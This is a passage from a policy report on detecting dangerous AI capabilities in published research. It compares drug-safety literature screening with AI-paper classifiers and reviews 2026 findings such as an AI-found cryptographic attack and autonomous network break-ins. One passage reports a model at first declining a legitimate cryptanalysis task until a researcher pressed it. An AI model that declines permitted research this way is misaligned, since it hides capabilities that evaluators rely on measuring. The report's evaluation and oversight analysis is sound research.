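Cochrane updates the trial classifier with the volunteers' labels, but this only partly protects against drift. Apart from records with short abstracts, the volunteers see only what the classifier has accepted. If it rejects a new style of trial report, nobody labels those reports and the classifier can't learn from them. Thomas and colleagues don't describe any regular sampling of rejected records. They expect review teams to find some of the lost studies in other ways, such as checking reference lists or contacting researchers.

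Retraining also takes time. Cochrane put its COVID-19 classifier into use in late January 2021, more than three months after the training data ended on October 18, 2020. AI research can change a lot in that time, as the rapid spread of AI use in mathematics preprints shows. A language model that screens papers against written criteria doesn't need retraining, but the criteria also go out of date, and an institute that switches to a newer model has to measure recall again.

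### How EMA searches for side effects

The law requires drug companies in the European Economic Area to monitor the medical literature for suspected side effects of their products. They report each case to national safety databases and EudraVigilance, the EU's central database. If dozens of companies sell the same drug, they may all find the same article and report the same patient. EU law therefore requires the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to search selected literature for some widely sold substances on the companies' behalf. The companies remain responsible for all other substances and journals.

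EMA's *Detailed guide regarding the monitoring of medical literature* (2015) describes the procedure. The contractor searches one large biomedical database every weekday and two specialised ones, on drug therapy and complementary medicine, once a month. Each query consists of a substance's names and synonyms, joined by "or", generally with no restriction on language. Papers don't also have to contain a word for harm, so the search avoids the problem the STAIRS searchers had when they lost documents by requiring several terms at once. The number of results is manageable because most medical papers don't mention the drug. Searching for a list of AI model names would exclude much less of the AI literature, since so many papers test a well-known model.

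The contractor's staff assess each record within one calendar day of the search, using the title, keywords and abstract. They archive rejected records with the reason for rejection, and obtain the full text of the others, with a translation if necessary. They must report serious reactions from anywhere in the world within seven days, and non-serious reactions from the European Economic Area within 21 days. If the full article doesn't arrive in time, they report what the record contains and add the rest later. An AI monitor could adopt the same rule and send a preliminary alert before anyone has reproduced a result.

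The contractor could meet every deadline and still have poor recall, because each deadline is counted from when the contractor becomes aware of a record with enough information for a valid report. An article that the staff overlook never has a deadline. The deadlines also leave out the time an article takes to reach the database. EMA shortened this delay for some articles in April 2024 by adding a search of MEDLINE, a large US index of medical journals. According to EMA's *Medical literature monitoring*, the main database, Embase, already included the same articles but received them later.

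EMA's guide provides for two independent audits a year of the contractor and surveys of drug companies and national regulators every six months. EMA also publishes the search results, with the reason for each exclusion. Publishing them may be the best check on recall, because companies know their own drugs and can point out articles that the staff wrongly rejected. When EMA surveyed companies, 83% agreed that the staff were proficient at screening, but the comments included complaints about missing cases. The guide also calls for quality controls on completeness but sets no recall target.

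EMA deals with drift by updating search terms and screening criteria, partly in response to feedback from companies. In June 2020 it added to its monitoring list nine substances that researchers were testing against COVID-19, including ivermectin and chloroquine. This brought the list to 309 groups of active substances and 100 groups of herbal ones. EMA's budget limits how many substances it can cover.

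The definition of a valid case also makes the service less vulnerable to drift. A report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction, so a new side effect qualifies as easily as a familiar one. An institute could define AI warnings similarly, by asking for a named system, a harmful task, a measured result and the amount of human help. Software would then not need past examples of the same danger to pass a paper on, though readers would still have to judge whether the result was dangerous.

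### Why one missed article matters less in drug safety

In the ten years after July 2015, the service created over 58,000 cases and sent more than 101,000 reports, including follow-ups, to EudraVigilance, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). That is about 10,000 reports a year, whereas EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports on authorised medicines in 2025, many of them from doctors and patients. Reports on other patients can therefore still reveal a side effect that the literature screeners miss.

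Regulators also look for patterns across these reports. In 2025 the EU's drug-safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals (evidence of possible new risks that deserved investigation) and recommended changes to product information in 26 cases. An AI monitor has no comparable flow of reports to make up for a missed paper.

### Evidence and guidance on automating drug-safety screening

European regulators have begun to use AI to screen scientific literature for drug reactions. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) includes this among the uses in the regulators' shared catalogue of AI tools. There is still little published evidence on how much such tools miss. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review from August 2026, found only four main empirical studies of literature screening and retrieval. One found that performance varied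 substantially with the model and the prompt.

*LitAutoScreener*, a study published in September 2025, tested three models, all now superseded, on articles about the safety of respiratory syncytial virus vaccines. GPT-4o had a recall of 100%, a Kimi model 99.1% and a DeepSeek model 98.3%. These percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 115 relevant records. If so, GPT-4o's perfect score shows only that its true recall was probably above 97%.

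Language models have also fallen short of Cochrane's requirement in screening medical literature more broadly. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening* (Sandner, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 approaches from 11 papers. Several had a recall above 95%, but none consistently reached 99%. The literature search dates from June 2024, so it covers GPT-4 and earlier models, and current ones may do better.

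*Validation of a Natural Language Machine Learning Model for Safety Literature Surveillance* (2024) describes how the drug company AstraZeneca tested its own screening model on live work. Human teams screened in parallel with the model, and the researchers used recall as the main measure because the biggest risk was missing a safety signal. An institute could likewise compare its software with its readers on incoming papers, without losing any warnings the readers would have caught. Repeating the comparison every few months would help detect drift.

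The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which develops international guidance on drug safety, published *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* in December 2025. Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of drugs for side effects. CIOMS (2025) summarised the principles in the minutes of a June 2025 meeting. Under these principles, safeguards should match the stakes of each use, and there should be strong evidence that a system is valid and robust. Depending on the degree of human oversight, a person may take part in each decision, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or keep overall control of how it is used.

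### When AI may replace a human screener

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which set standards for evidence reviews, published a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr et al., 2025). Under the statement, a review's authors are responsible for any decision to use AI. They must keep human oversight, report fully how they used AI and show that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. The four organisations also support the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations.

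The statement gives no general permission to replace human screeners, nor does it forbid it, but review authors must justify their choice with evidence. Its key messages contain no recall figure, and the 99% requirement is Cochrane's rule for classifiers in its own systems. The trial classifier met that requirement in a large test, and Cochrane lets it reject records without anyone reading them. A team that wants to use a language model in the same way would need its own evidence that the model is reliable enough for its review. Noel-Storr and Thomas, who helped develop both of Cochrane's classifiers, also co-wrote the statement, so the position comes partly from people who have put such software into use.

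### How AI monitoring compares

| | Randomised trials | COVID-19 studies | Drug side effects | AI warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of labels | 20,454 trials in the training data | 20,878 studies in seven months | About 5,800 cases a year | Perhaps 100 a year or fewer |
| Stability of the category | Fixed definition | Fixed disease, changing subjects | Fixed form of report, new reactions | Standard rises as AI improves |
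| Duty to report to the service | None | None | Drug companies, by law | None for most authors |
| Main cost of delay | Review is out of date for longer | Worse decisions during a pandemic | More patients at risk | Less time to prepare defences |

The COVID-19 register is the most similar to AI capability screening in how its subject changes, and EMA's service is the most similar in the consequences of delay. Both have more relevant papers to find than AI capability screening does.

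The company that sells a drug is legally required to search the literature for safety problems with it, whoever wrote the article. A similar rule for AI would require developers to search for dangerous findings about their own models and report them. The institute could then compare these searches with its own. Developers might be reluctant to report findings that could lead to restrictions on their products, although drug companies have the same conflict of interest. Some findings, such as a new training method that makes any model better at hacking, would also have no single company responsible for reporting them.

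EMA's schedule would be too slow for some AI warnings. An article on a serious reaction that appears only in one of the specialised databases could take up to a month to be found, a day to be screened and another week to be reported, which is more than five weeks in total. An AI monitor can search daily, because a language model could screen an average day's AI abstracts for little more than a dollar at the price given earlier.

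## Existing efforts to monitor AI research papers

Several groups already use software to sort AI papers, but mostly to plan or count research rather than to warn of dangers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, clusters papers by their citations and shows experts some of the most active clusters. Other projects use language models to label papers as safety research. Both approaches can work as intended and still miss the first paper on a new danger. It is unclear how well a language model would recognise the importance of such a paper. When researchers asked models which of two safety proposals was better, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

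### CSET's clusters and expert workshop

Probasco and Schoeberl (2024), in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, describe a method for finding research that an organisation doesn't already follow. They tried it for the US Department of Defense. They began with papers by authors at defence-affiliated institutions, because a keyword search would have favoured subjects that people already knew to look for. They located these papers on CSET's Map of Science, which sorts the world's academic literature into clusters of papers that often cite each other. The defence papers appeared in 34,387 of the map's 85,643 clusters.

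That is far too many to discuss, so Probasco and Schoeberl narrowed them down using metadata. They kept a cluster only if it met all of these conditions:

- One of its central or most-cited papers came from the defence set.
- Papers in other clusters cited its defence papers.
- Its recent papers ranked in the 80th percentile or higher for citations from other clusters.
- CSET's software classed at least half of its papers as AI research.

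Seventeen clusters remained. All of them had also grown quickly, judging by their number of papers from the past five years compared with clusters of similar size and age.

Six people who knew how the department uses AI received the list a week before a workshop. One cluster, on forging images and detecting forgeries, surprised them, and they thought it could matter for disinformation and clandestine operations. They also noticed that eight clusters on robots and navigation might together affect the department's plans for drones. The key phrases that software extracted for each cluster were of limited use, and participants had to read titles and abstracts to understand what a cluster was about. Participants with the largest personal networks benefited least from the list.

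This is modest evidence that the method can broaden a discussion, which is all that Probasco and Schoeberl claim for it. They had no independent list of emerging subjects that the method should have found, so they couldn't measure its recall. The list it produced had one conspicuous gap, with no cluster on large language models two years after the release of ChatGPT. The experts noticed this because everyone in the field knew about language models by then, but they could not have noticed the absence of a subject they had never heard of.

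### Why citations and cluster growth come late

Probasco and Schoeberl attribute the omission partly to delay, since papers appear after the discoveries they report and clusters form later still. CSET redraws its map only every two years, so very new research may be grouped into an older cluster. If papers are published at a steady rate, the average time between a paper's publication and the next map is one year. AI use in mathematics preprints spread within four months, so a similar change could happen entirely between two maps.

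Redrawing the map every week would not remove the delay, because a paper gains a citation only after another researcher has read it, done some work and written up the results. Growth takes even longer to show when it is measured over five years. If a cluster produces 20 papers a year and then 40 in the latest year, its annual output has doubled, but its five-year total has risen only from 100 to 120. The first paper to report a dangerous capability adds just one to the total, so measuring growth can't single out that paper and can only detect other researchers' response to it.

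The workshop's list included research that was already years old. In the median cluster, the average paper was 7.6 years old. Even in the youngest cluster, on reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from images, the average was over three years. The image-forgery cluster surprised the experts, although its papers were almost eight years old on average and the people working in that area already knew about the research.

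Predicting citations might avoid the wait for them to accumulate. But frontier models did badly on *TastyBench*, an early-stage benchmark in which they compared summaries of papers and predicted which would gain citations faster. Its creators suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of good research. It is probably a worse measure of danger, because people often cite a paper for its dataset or method.

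Citations would be more useful for finding a monitor's past mistakes. If software rejected a paper in March and 100 other papers cite it by December, someone should review it again.

### Software that labels AI safety papers

CSET also has a classifier that labels individual papers as AI safety research. According to *How we define AI safety tools*, a page from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, the team wrote simple rules based on keywords and other clues, such as publication year, and kept those with at least 74% precision on a development set. The team then used these rules to label a much larger set of papers and trained the classifier on those labels. The 74% minimum applies to the rules rather than the finished classifier, and it doesn't measure how many safety papers the rules miss. A classifier trained this way may also depend on familiar words, as the rules do.

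According to the description of a CSET dataset, the safety classifier runs only on papers that other software has already labelled as AI, computer vision, robotics or language processing. A chemistry paper in which a model designs a toxin might never reach it. CSET has done some testing of the earlier labelling step. Its *Identifying AI Research* compares several ways of finding English-language AI papers and recommends a classifier trained on arXiv's subject labels, because the alternatives had lower recall on important conference papers and made far more errors on arXiv preprints.

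ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the safety classifier found about 45,000 articles released between 2018 and 2023. It cautions that some are false positives and that the count omits research published only in Chinese. CSET (2026) released a new version of its classifier data for public use in May.

CSET also labels papers on other subjects, including cybersecurity and the development of language models. ETO's *New features* explains that, for language models and chip design, a commercial generative model screens potentially relevant papers using a chain of prompts. An institute worried about automated hacking could start with the papers that have both the cybersecurity and language-model labels, but it would miss any paper that either classifier had missed.

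A newer tracker covers the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model reads the title and abstract of every accepted paper, and the tracker's website shows the results with the model's reasoning. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that 2,328 papers from 2019 to 2026, or 4.2%, were about safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, whose papers were not yet available. The tracker is better suited to studying the field than to detecting new findings quickly, because it leaves out preprints that no conference has accepted, as well as reports and blog posts, where some capability findings first appear.

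Other projects have labelled safety papers for a single study. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) filtered papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then checked the papers that contained at least one keyword, leaving 6,442. This is a reasonable way to compare two research communities, but a monitor that copied it would miss every warning that contained none of the keywords, because the model would never receive those papers. Filtering by subject category can also exclude relevant papers. One developer mapping arXiv papers by the similarity of their abstracts kept only those in the AI category, and later recognised this as a major mistake.

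*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI safety research deals with anti-Blackness, uses a better check on labels. The researchers had a second model, from a different family, relabel samples of the papers, and people judged cases on which the two models disagreed. All four errors found in one category were papers that the first model had missed, so the researchers treat their count as a minimum. The check is useful and takes little work, but it can't reveal a paper that both models wrongly rejected. The researchers also compared their labels with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, whose safety category was broader because it included robustness and explainability, and concluded that the scope of safety is a matter of definition. ETO's *Documentation* likewise says of CSET's labels that there is "no objectively correct answer" to whether an article is AI safety research.

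None of these checks measures recall for early warnings, because the projects label papers by subject, not by whether they report a dangerous capability. The safety label is too broad for early warning. If 8.3% of the 100,000 AI papers a year were about safety, people would need almost 700 hours to read the abstracts, most of which would describe safeguards or harmless tests. The label would also miss any warning in a paper that isn't about safety. Government institutes and AI companies may run private monitors better suited to early warning, but outsiders can't judge them without knowing their error rates.

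### Looking for unintentional safety research

One proposal from the AI safety community, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, is to search technical papers systematically for "unintentional AI safety research", meaning results that matter for safety even though the researchers were studying something else.

The main example is Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built to discover useful rules of thumb. Eurisko exploited a loophole in the rules of the role-playing game *Traveller TCS* and won the US national championship in 1981 and 1982. Lenat inadvertently demonstrated what researchers now call specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of a goal in a way nobody intended.

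Eurisko is a good example of the kind of paper a subject classifier would miss, but it is weaker evidence that a systematic search would have found it. People recognise its importance now because they know what came later. A reader in 1983 would have needed to see a clever win at a game as a sign of a general problem that did not yet have its current name. Famous examples may also be easier to spot than the rest, because somebody noticed them without a systematic search.

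The proposal describes three ways to screen papers. An organisation could hire experts, but there are probably too few of them, and most would prefer to do their own research. It could ask the public for suggestions, but might receive mostly bad ones, as a police tip line does. Or it could train a language model on AI papers, have safety researchers correct the model's choices, and use it to send regular reports to subscribers. If those researchers overlooked a certain kind of finding, they would teach the model to overlook it too.

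The language-model option has become much easier since then, because an institute can now write its criteria into a prompt instead of training a model. The proposal leaves open how to tell whether the search is working, which remains a problem even with better models. Counting the useful papers in the reports would measure precision but not recall.

### How well models judge safety proposals

Finding unintentional safety research requires judging a paper's importance as well as its subject. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by having models pick which of two safety research proposals a researcher preferred. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes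 only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart.

Anthropic's Fable 5, since superseded, scored highest, at 60%. The test used few pairs of proposals, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, and Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with the labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

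Researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs before discussion and filtering, hardly more than chance, so the human figure of 77% describes the clearest cases. A monitor's readers must also judge borderline ones. In a comment on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE*, one reader objects that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might well improve the results of both, as Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest.

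Two of the models' weaknesses would matter for screening papers. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the probabilities the models gave by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question in the prompt, although they were told not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it scored only about 25% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A model screening AI papers could similarly favour a paper that closely matches the wording of the criteria over one with a more serious result.

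Models do much better when the goal is fixed and the outcome is measurable. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research problems and compared how efficiently they chose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power. But the models did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning et al., 2026) tested models that had to propose the research themselves, comparing more than 90,000 proposals with papers published later. The models matched human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

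### Choosing a proposal and recognising a warning

A model that scores low on TASTE may still be good at recognising warnings. Readers of a proposal have to predict whether the research would work, while readers of a paper that reports a successful break-in have a result to check. When Baig and colleagues analysed the experts' discussions, they found that 23% of disagreements came from different predictions about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from the weight given to importance, novelty and feasibility. Ignorance of earlier work caused only 9%, but it would probably cause more trouble with warnings, because a result is alarming only if models could not do the same thing before.

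Screening is harder in another respect. Every pair on TASTE has a preferred proposal, and a model that guesses gets half of them right. A monitor has to decide about each paper separately, and about 999 in 1,000 are irrelevant. Suppose a model scores every paper for danger, and let $A$ be the chance that a warning gets a higher score than an irrelevant paper. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, the share of irrelevant papers that the model must flag to reach a recall of $R$ is

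$$F = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(R) - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a recall of 95% on 100,000 papers, of which 100 are warnings, this gives:

| Pairs ranked correctly | Irrelevant papers flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | about 90,000 |
| 77% | 73% | about 73,000 |
| 90% | 43% | about 43,000 |
| 99% | 5% | about 5,000 |

Even a model that ranked nine in ten pairs correctly would be nearly useless as a filter. The first two rows use the scores of Fable 5 and the experts on TASTE only for illustration, since telling a warning from a randomly chosen AI paper is usually far easier than choosing between two safety proposals. Near misses are the difficult cases, so a more relevant test would mix past warnings with near misses from the same months, such as papers on new hacking exercises that every model failed. The model would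 have to judge each paper separately, with information about what AI could do at the time and nothing from later.

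## Five AI capability findings of 2026 and how they became public

Better screening helps only if warnings appear in papers that a monitor collects. Five of the most prominent AI capability findings of 2026 suggest that many appear elsewhere. One was an arXiv paper whose title and abstract did not mention AI. AI companies and evaluators published the other four on their websites. Two of those four came out months after the first signs appeared in internal data, and one of those two came out without most of its supporting evidence.

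### Attacks on a signature scheme and on two assumptions

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard after two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. A researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography had the model Claude Mythos Preview look for weaknesses. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had exploited before, in about 60 hours and at a cost of roughly $100,000. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million.

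Nobody was using HAWK yet, and larger keys are still impractical to break. But the attack is a serious warning, because a model that can do this might also find flaws in ciphers that people rely on.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it four to eight weeks later, on July 28. US government and industry partners received advance copies. An institute would have needed contacts among these groups to learn of the attack before publication.

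Anthropic published the attack in full, with demonstration code, but only summarised several later ones. One of these recovers the key of a cipher for low-power devices in under an hour on a desktop computer, but only when the cipher is weakened from 24 rounds of scrambling to 13. Anthropic plans to publish the details after more checking. Checking an attack can take much longer than finding it. Mythos Preview took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct.

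A screener would have flagged the announcement from its title alone. The technical paper would have been harder to spot if its abstract was mainly about lattices, the structures HAWK is based on. A monitor could also have learned of the result in August from *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), published by Leiden University, where one of HAWK's designers works.

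The October finding concerns two standard problems in computer science. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. Researchers had long assumed that no algorithm could solve the first in substantially fewer than $n^2$ steps or the second in substantially fewer than $n^3$, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions with algorithms that take about $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps. The practical gain is negligible. For a list of a billion numbers, the first algorithm saves a factor of

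$$(10^9)^{0.0008} \approx 1.017$$

or less than 2%, and overheads would probably cancel that out.

How the algorithm was found matters more for early warning. According to the notes at the end of the paper, an Anthropic employee asked an internal research model, still unnamed, to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that are secure only if a related problem is hard. The model instead produced an algorithm that undermines that assumption. It did so in one session, with 16 million tokens (word fragments) of output and no human input. Anthropic shared the result with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement, and they submitted their paper on October 5. Vassilevska Williams also described the AI's part in a separate note.

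None of this is in the abstract, which is about matrix products and triangles in graphs. The paper's arXiv categories are data structures and computational complexity, so a monitor of the AI category would not have collected it. A broader monitor would have collected it but rejected it, which would have been correct based on the abstract alone. Only software that read the full text would have found the notes. It seems better to count the paper as a warning about what AI can do in research without supervision, though a strict reader might say it doesn't quite qualify because faster route-finding harms nobody.

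### Two measurements of faster progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news-site summary, gives the main figures. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

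The estimate rests partly on an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

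Someone who followed only released models could easily have missed the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the scores of released models are compatible with steady progress apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. The scores of internal models rule out that interpretation, but no paper had reported them.

Anthropic had seen signs of the acceleration months earlier. In its public risk report in August, it said AI had accelerated its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less firm private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and listed a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of that version's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A monitor that correctly read the public report would therefore have produced too reassuring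 an answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out 16 weeks after July 15.

METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that the report had been redacted and to list important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report.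 White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

The second measurement came from OpenAI itself. Before a model learns to chat or use tools, it learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, means better predictions. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these figures in an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is seven times as fast. Perplexity,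 $e^L$ where $L$ is the loss, fell by about 2% a year before the break and by 14% a year after it.

OpenAI had a clear warning for less than the nine months between the break and publication. The lines locate the break only in hindsight, and in February one good model could have been a lucky exception. However, the chart places models at their release dates, and a developer can measure a model's loss before releasing it, so OpenAI could have had the data earlier than the chart shows. The test text also comes from OpenAI's own code, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurement, and the trend may not hold for other kinds of text.

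Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that publishing the figures took some consideration because they help competitors, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. The AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called their publication "great and rare transparency". A monitor can't count on other companies to publish such figures.

Of the two documents about the loss, OpenAI's would probably have been easier for a screener to miss. Its title is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and its short description presents perplexity as a way to measure progress and evaluate emerging capabilities, so a screener could easily take it for an essay on methods. Cotra and colleagues' title includes "acceleration", and their description gives the sevenfold figure.

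### Break-ins on a simulated network

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the British government's AI Security Institute on December 1, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. They did so in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and the institute did not plant a way in.

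Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The formula used earlier for screening tests gives $0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$, so the model's true success rate under these conditions is probably at least 78%. However, the conditions favoured the attacker, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The result is therefore evidence of the models' capabilities, but not of what a member of the public could get them to do.

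This is the easiest of the five to recognise as a warning, because the title and description make clear that models had solved a very hard hacking test. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the model was already in use, with its safeguards on, when the public warning came.

### What a monitor would have caught

The last column of the table is a judgement based on titles, abstracts and short descriptions, not the output of a screening system.

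| Finding | First observed | Published in 2026 | Withheld | Would a screener flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | By June | July 28, Anthropic's website | Details of later attacks | Yes |
| Two hardness assumptions refuted | By September | October 5, arXiv | Identity of the model | No |
| Faster progress at Anthropic | By August, in internal data | November 5, METR's website | Most of the key evidence | Yes |
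| Faster fall in OpenAI's loss | From February, in hindsight | November 22, OpenAI's website | Test text | Probably not from OpenAI's page, but yes from METR's |
| Break-ins on Zero Energy | After April | December 1, the institute's website | Unclear | Yes |

A monitor that covered only arXiv would have collected a paper on just one of the five findings, and would not have flagged it from the title and abstract. Screening the full text could have caught it. This assumes that the other four were not also posted on arXiv. The technical paper on HAWK is the most likely exception, although cryptographers often use a separate server, the Cryptology ePrint Archive.

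A monitor that also covered the websites of laboratories and evaluators would have collected all five. It would have flagged four from titles and summaries, and could have caught the fifth from its full text. Much of the improvement comes from the evaluators' sites. With only arXiv and the companies' own sites, the same screener would probably have caught only the HAWK attack. Adding a few dozen websites takes little work compared with improving a classifier, and it addresses the first stage at which warnings are lost, when they never enter the corpus. Most existing monitors of AI research are built around papers and would need new software to collect web pages.

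These counts are not estimates of recall, because the list includes only findings that became known. It leaves out any capability that a company noticed but never published, and any reported in an obscure paper that nobody recognised as important. The list also favours websites over arXiv, since large companies and government institutes attract attention and publish on their own sites. In a fair sample of all warnings, arXiv's share might be much higher than one in five.

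### Bias and delay in capability testing

A monitor can find only what testers have already observed, and testers can be late too. Bova and colleagues model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024). They start from the propositions that more dangerous capabilities are probably harder for AI systems to achieve and that evaluators expect to test for them differently. They can then describe a set of tests as a function that gives a detection rate for each level of danger. The model does not specify the capabilities, so it applies to hacking as well as to pathogens.

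In this model, testing can give a biased estimate of how dangerous AI is, or testers can notice too late that AI has crossed a threshold at which policy was supposed to change. Bova and colleagues attribute these failures partly to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and partly to competition between AI companies.

A simplified calculation, which is not theirs, shows how the two failures are connected. Let $D(t)$ be the true level of danger in month $t$, and suppose that it rises by $v$ levels a month. If testers detect each new level $d$ months after it appears, their estimate is

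$$\hat{D}(t) = D(t-d) = D(t) - vd$$

The estimate is therefore too low by $vd$. If danger rises by one level a month and detection takes four months, the estimate is four levels too low. If danger rises twice as fast and detection still takes four months, the estimate is eight levels too low. So an acceleration like the one METR measured increases the error even if the delay stays the same.

The delay depends on the detection rate. If each monthly round of testing has a probability $q$ of revealing a capability that exists, finding it takes $1/q$ rounds on average, which is two rounds for $q = 0.5$ and ten for $q = 0.1$. Anthropic's work on AES shows why $q$ can be low. In the first runs, Claude declined to attempt an improvement, saying the cipher was too well studied. It found the new attack only after a researcher repeatedly pressed it to look for something original. Evaluators who accepted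 the first answer would have recorded the capability as absent.

The detection rate can also fall to zero once a model can complete the hardest available test, because a much stronger model gets the same score. The institute's April network could no longer separate the best models once one had completed it, which is a good reason to have built harder networks. Zero Energy separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but a perfect score doesn't show how much harder a network the newer models could break into. Graded tests help because partial success can give warning before a model crosses a threshold. CryptanalysisBench, which Anthropic built with three universities, covers many ciphers and could provide such warning in cryptography.

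For an institute that learns of capabilities from publications, the total delay is

$$d_{\text{total}} = d_{\text{testing}} + d_{\text{publication}} + d_{\text{triage}}$$

Searching every day instead of every week shortens the delay between publication and discovery by at most six days. Publication alone took up to nine months for OpenAI's loss figures. Competition probably also lengthens the delay before publication, since Anthropic said it redacted material because of what rivals might learn, and OpenAI hesitated for the same reason. Faster searching is still useful when an evaluator publishes promptly, but it can't shorten the delay before publication.

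### Reports that companies have to make

Laws can require companies to tell a regulator things they would not put in a paper. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest duties to large developers of the most advanced models. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The internal-use summaries are the most valuable for early warning, because three of the five findings came from an internal model or internal data.

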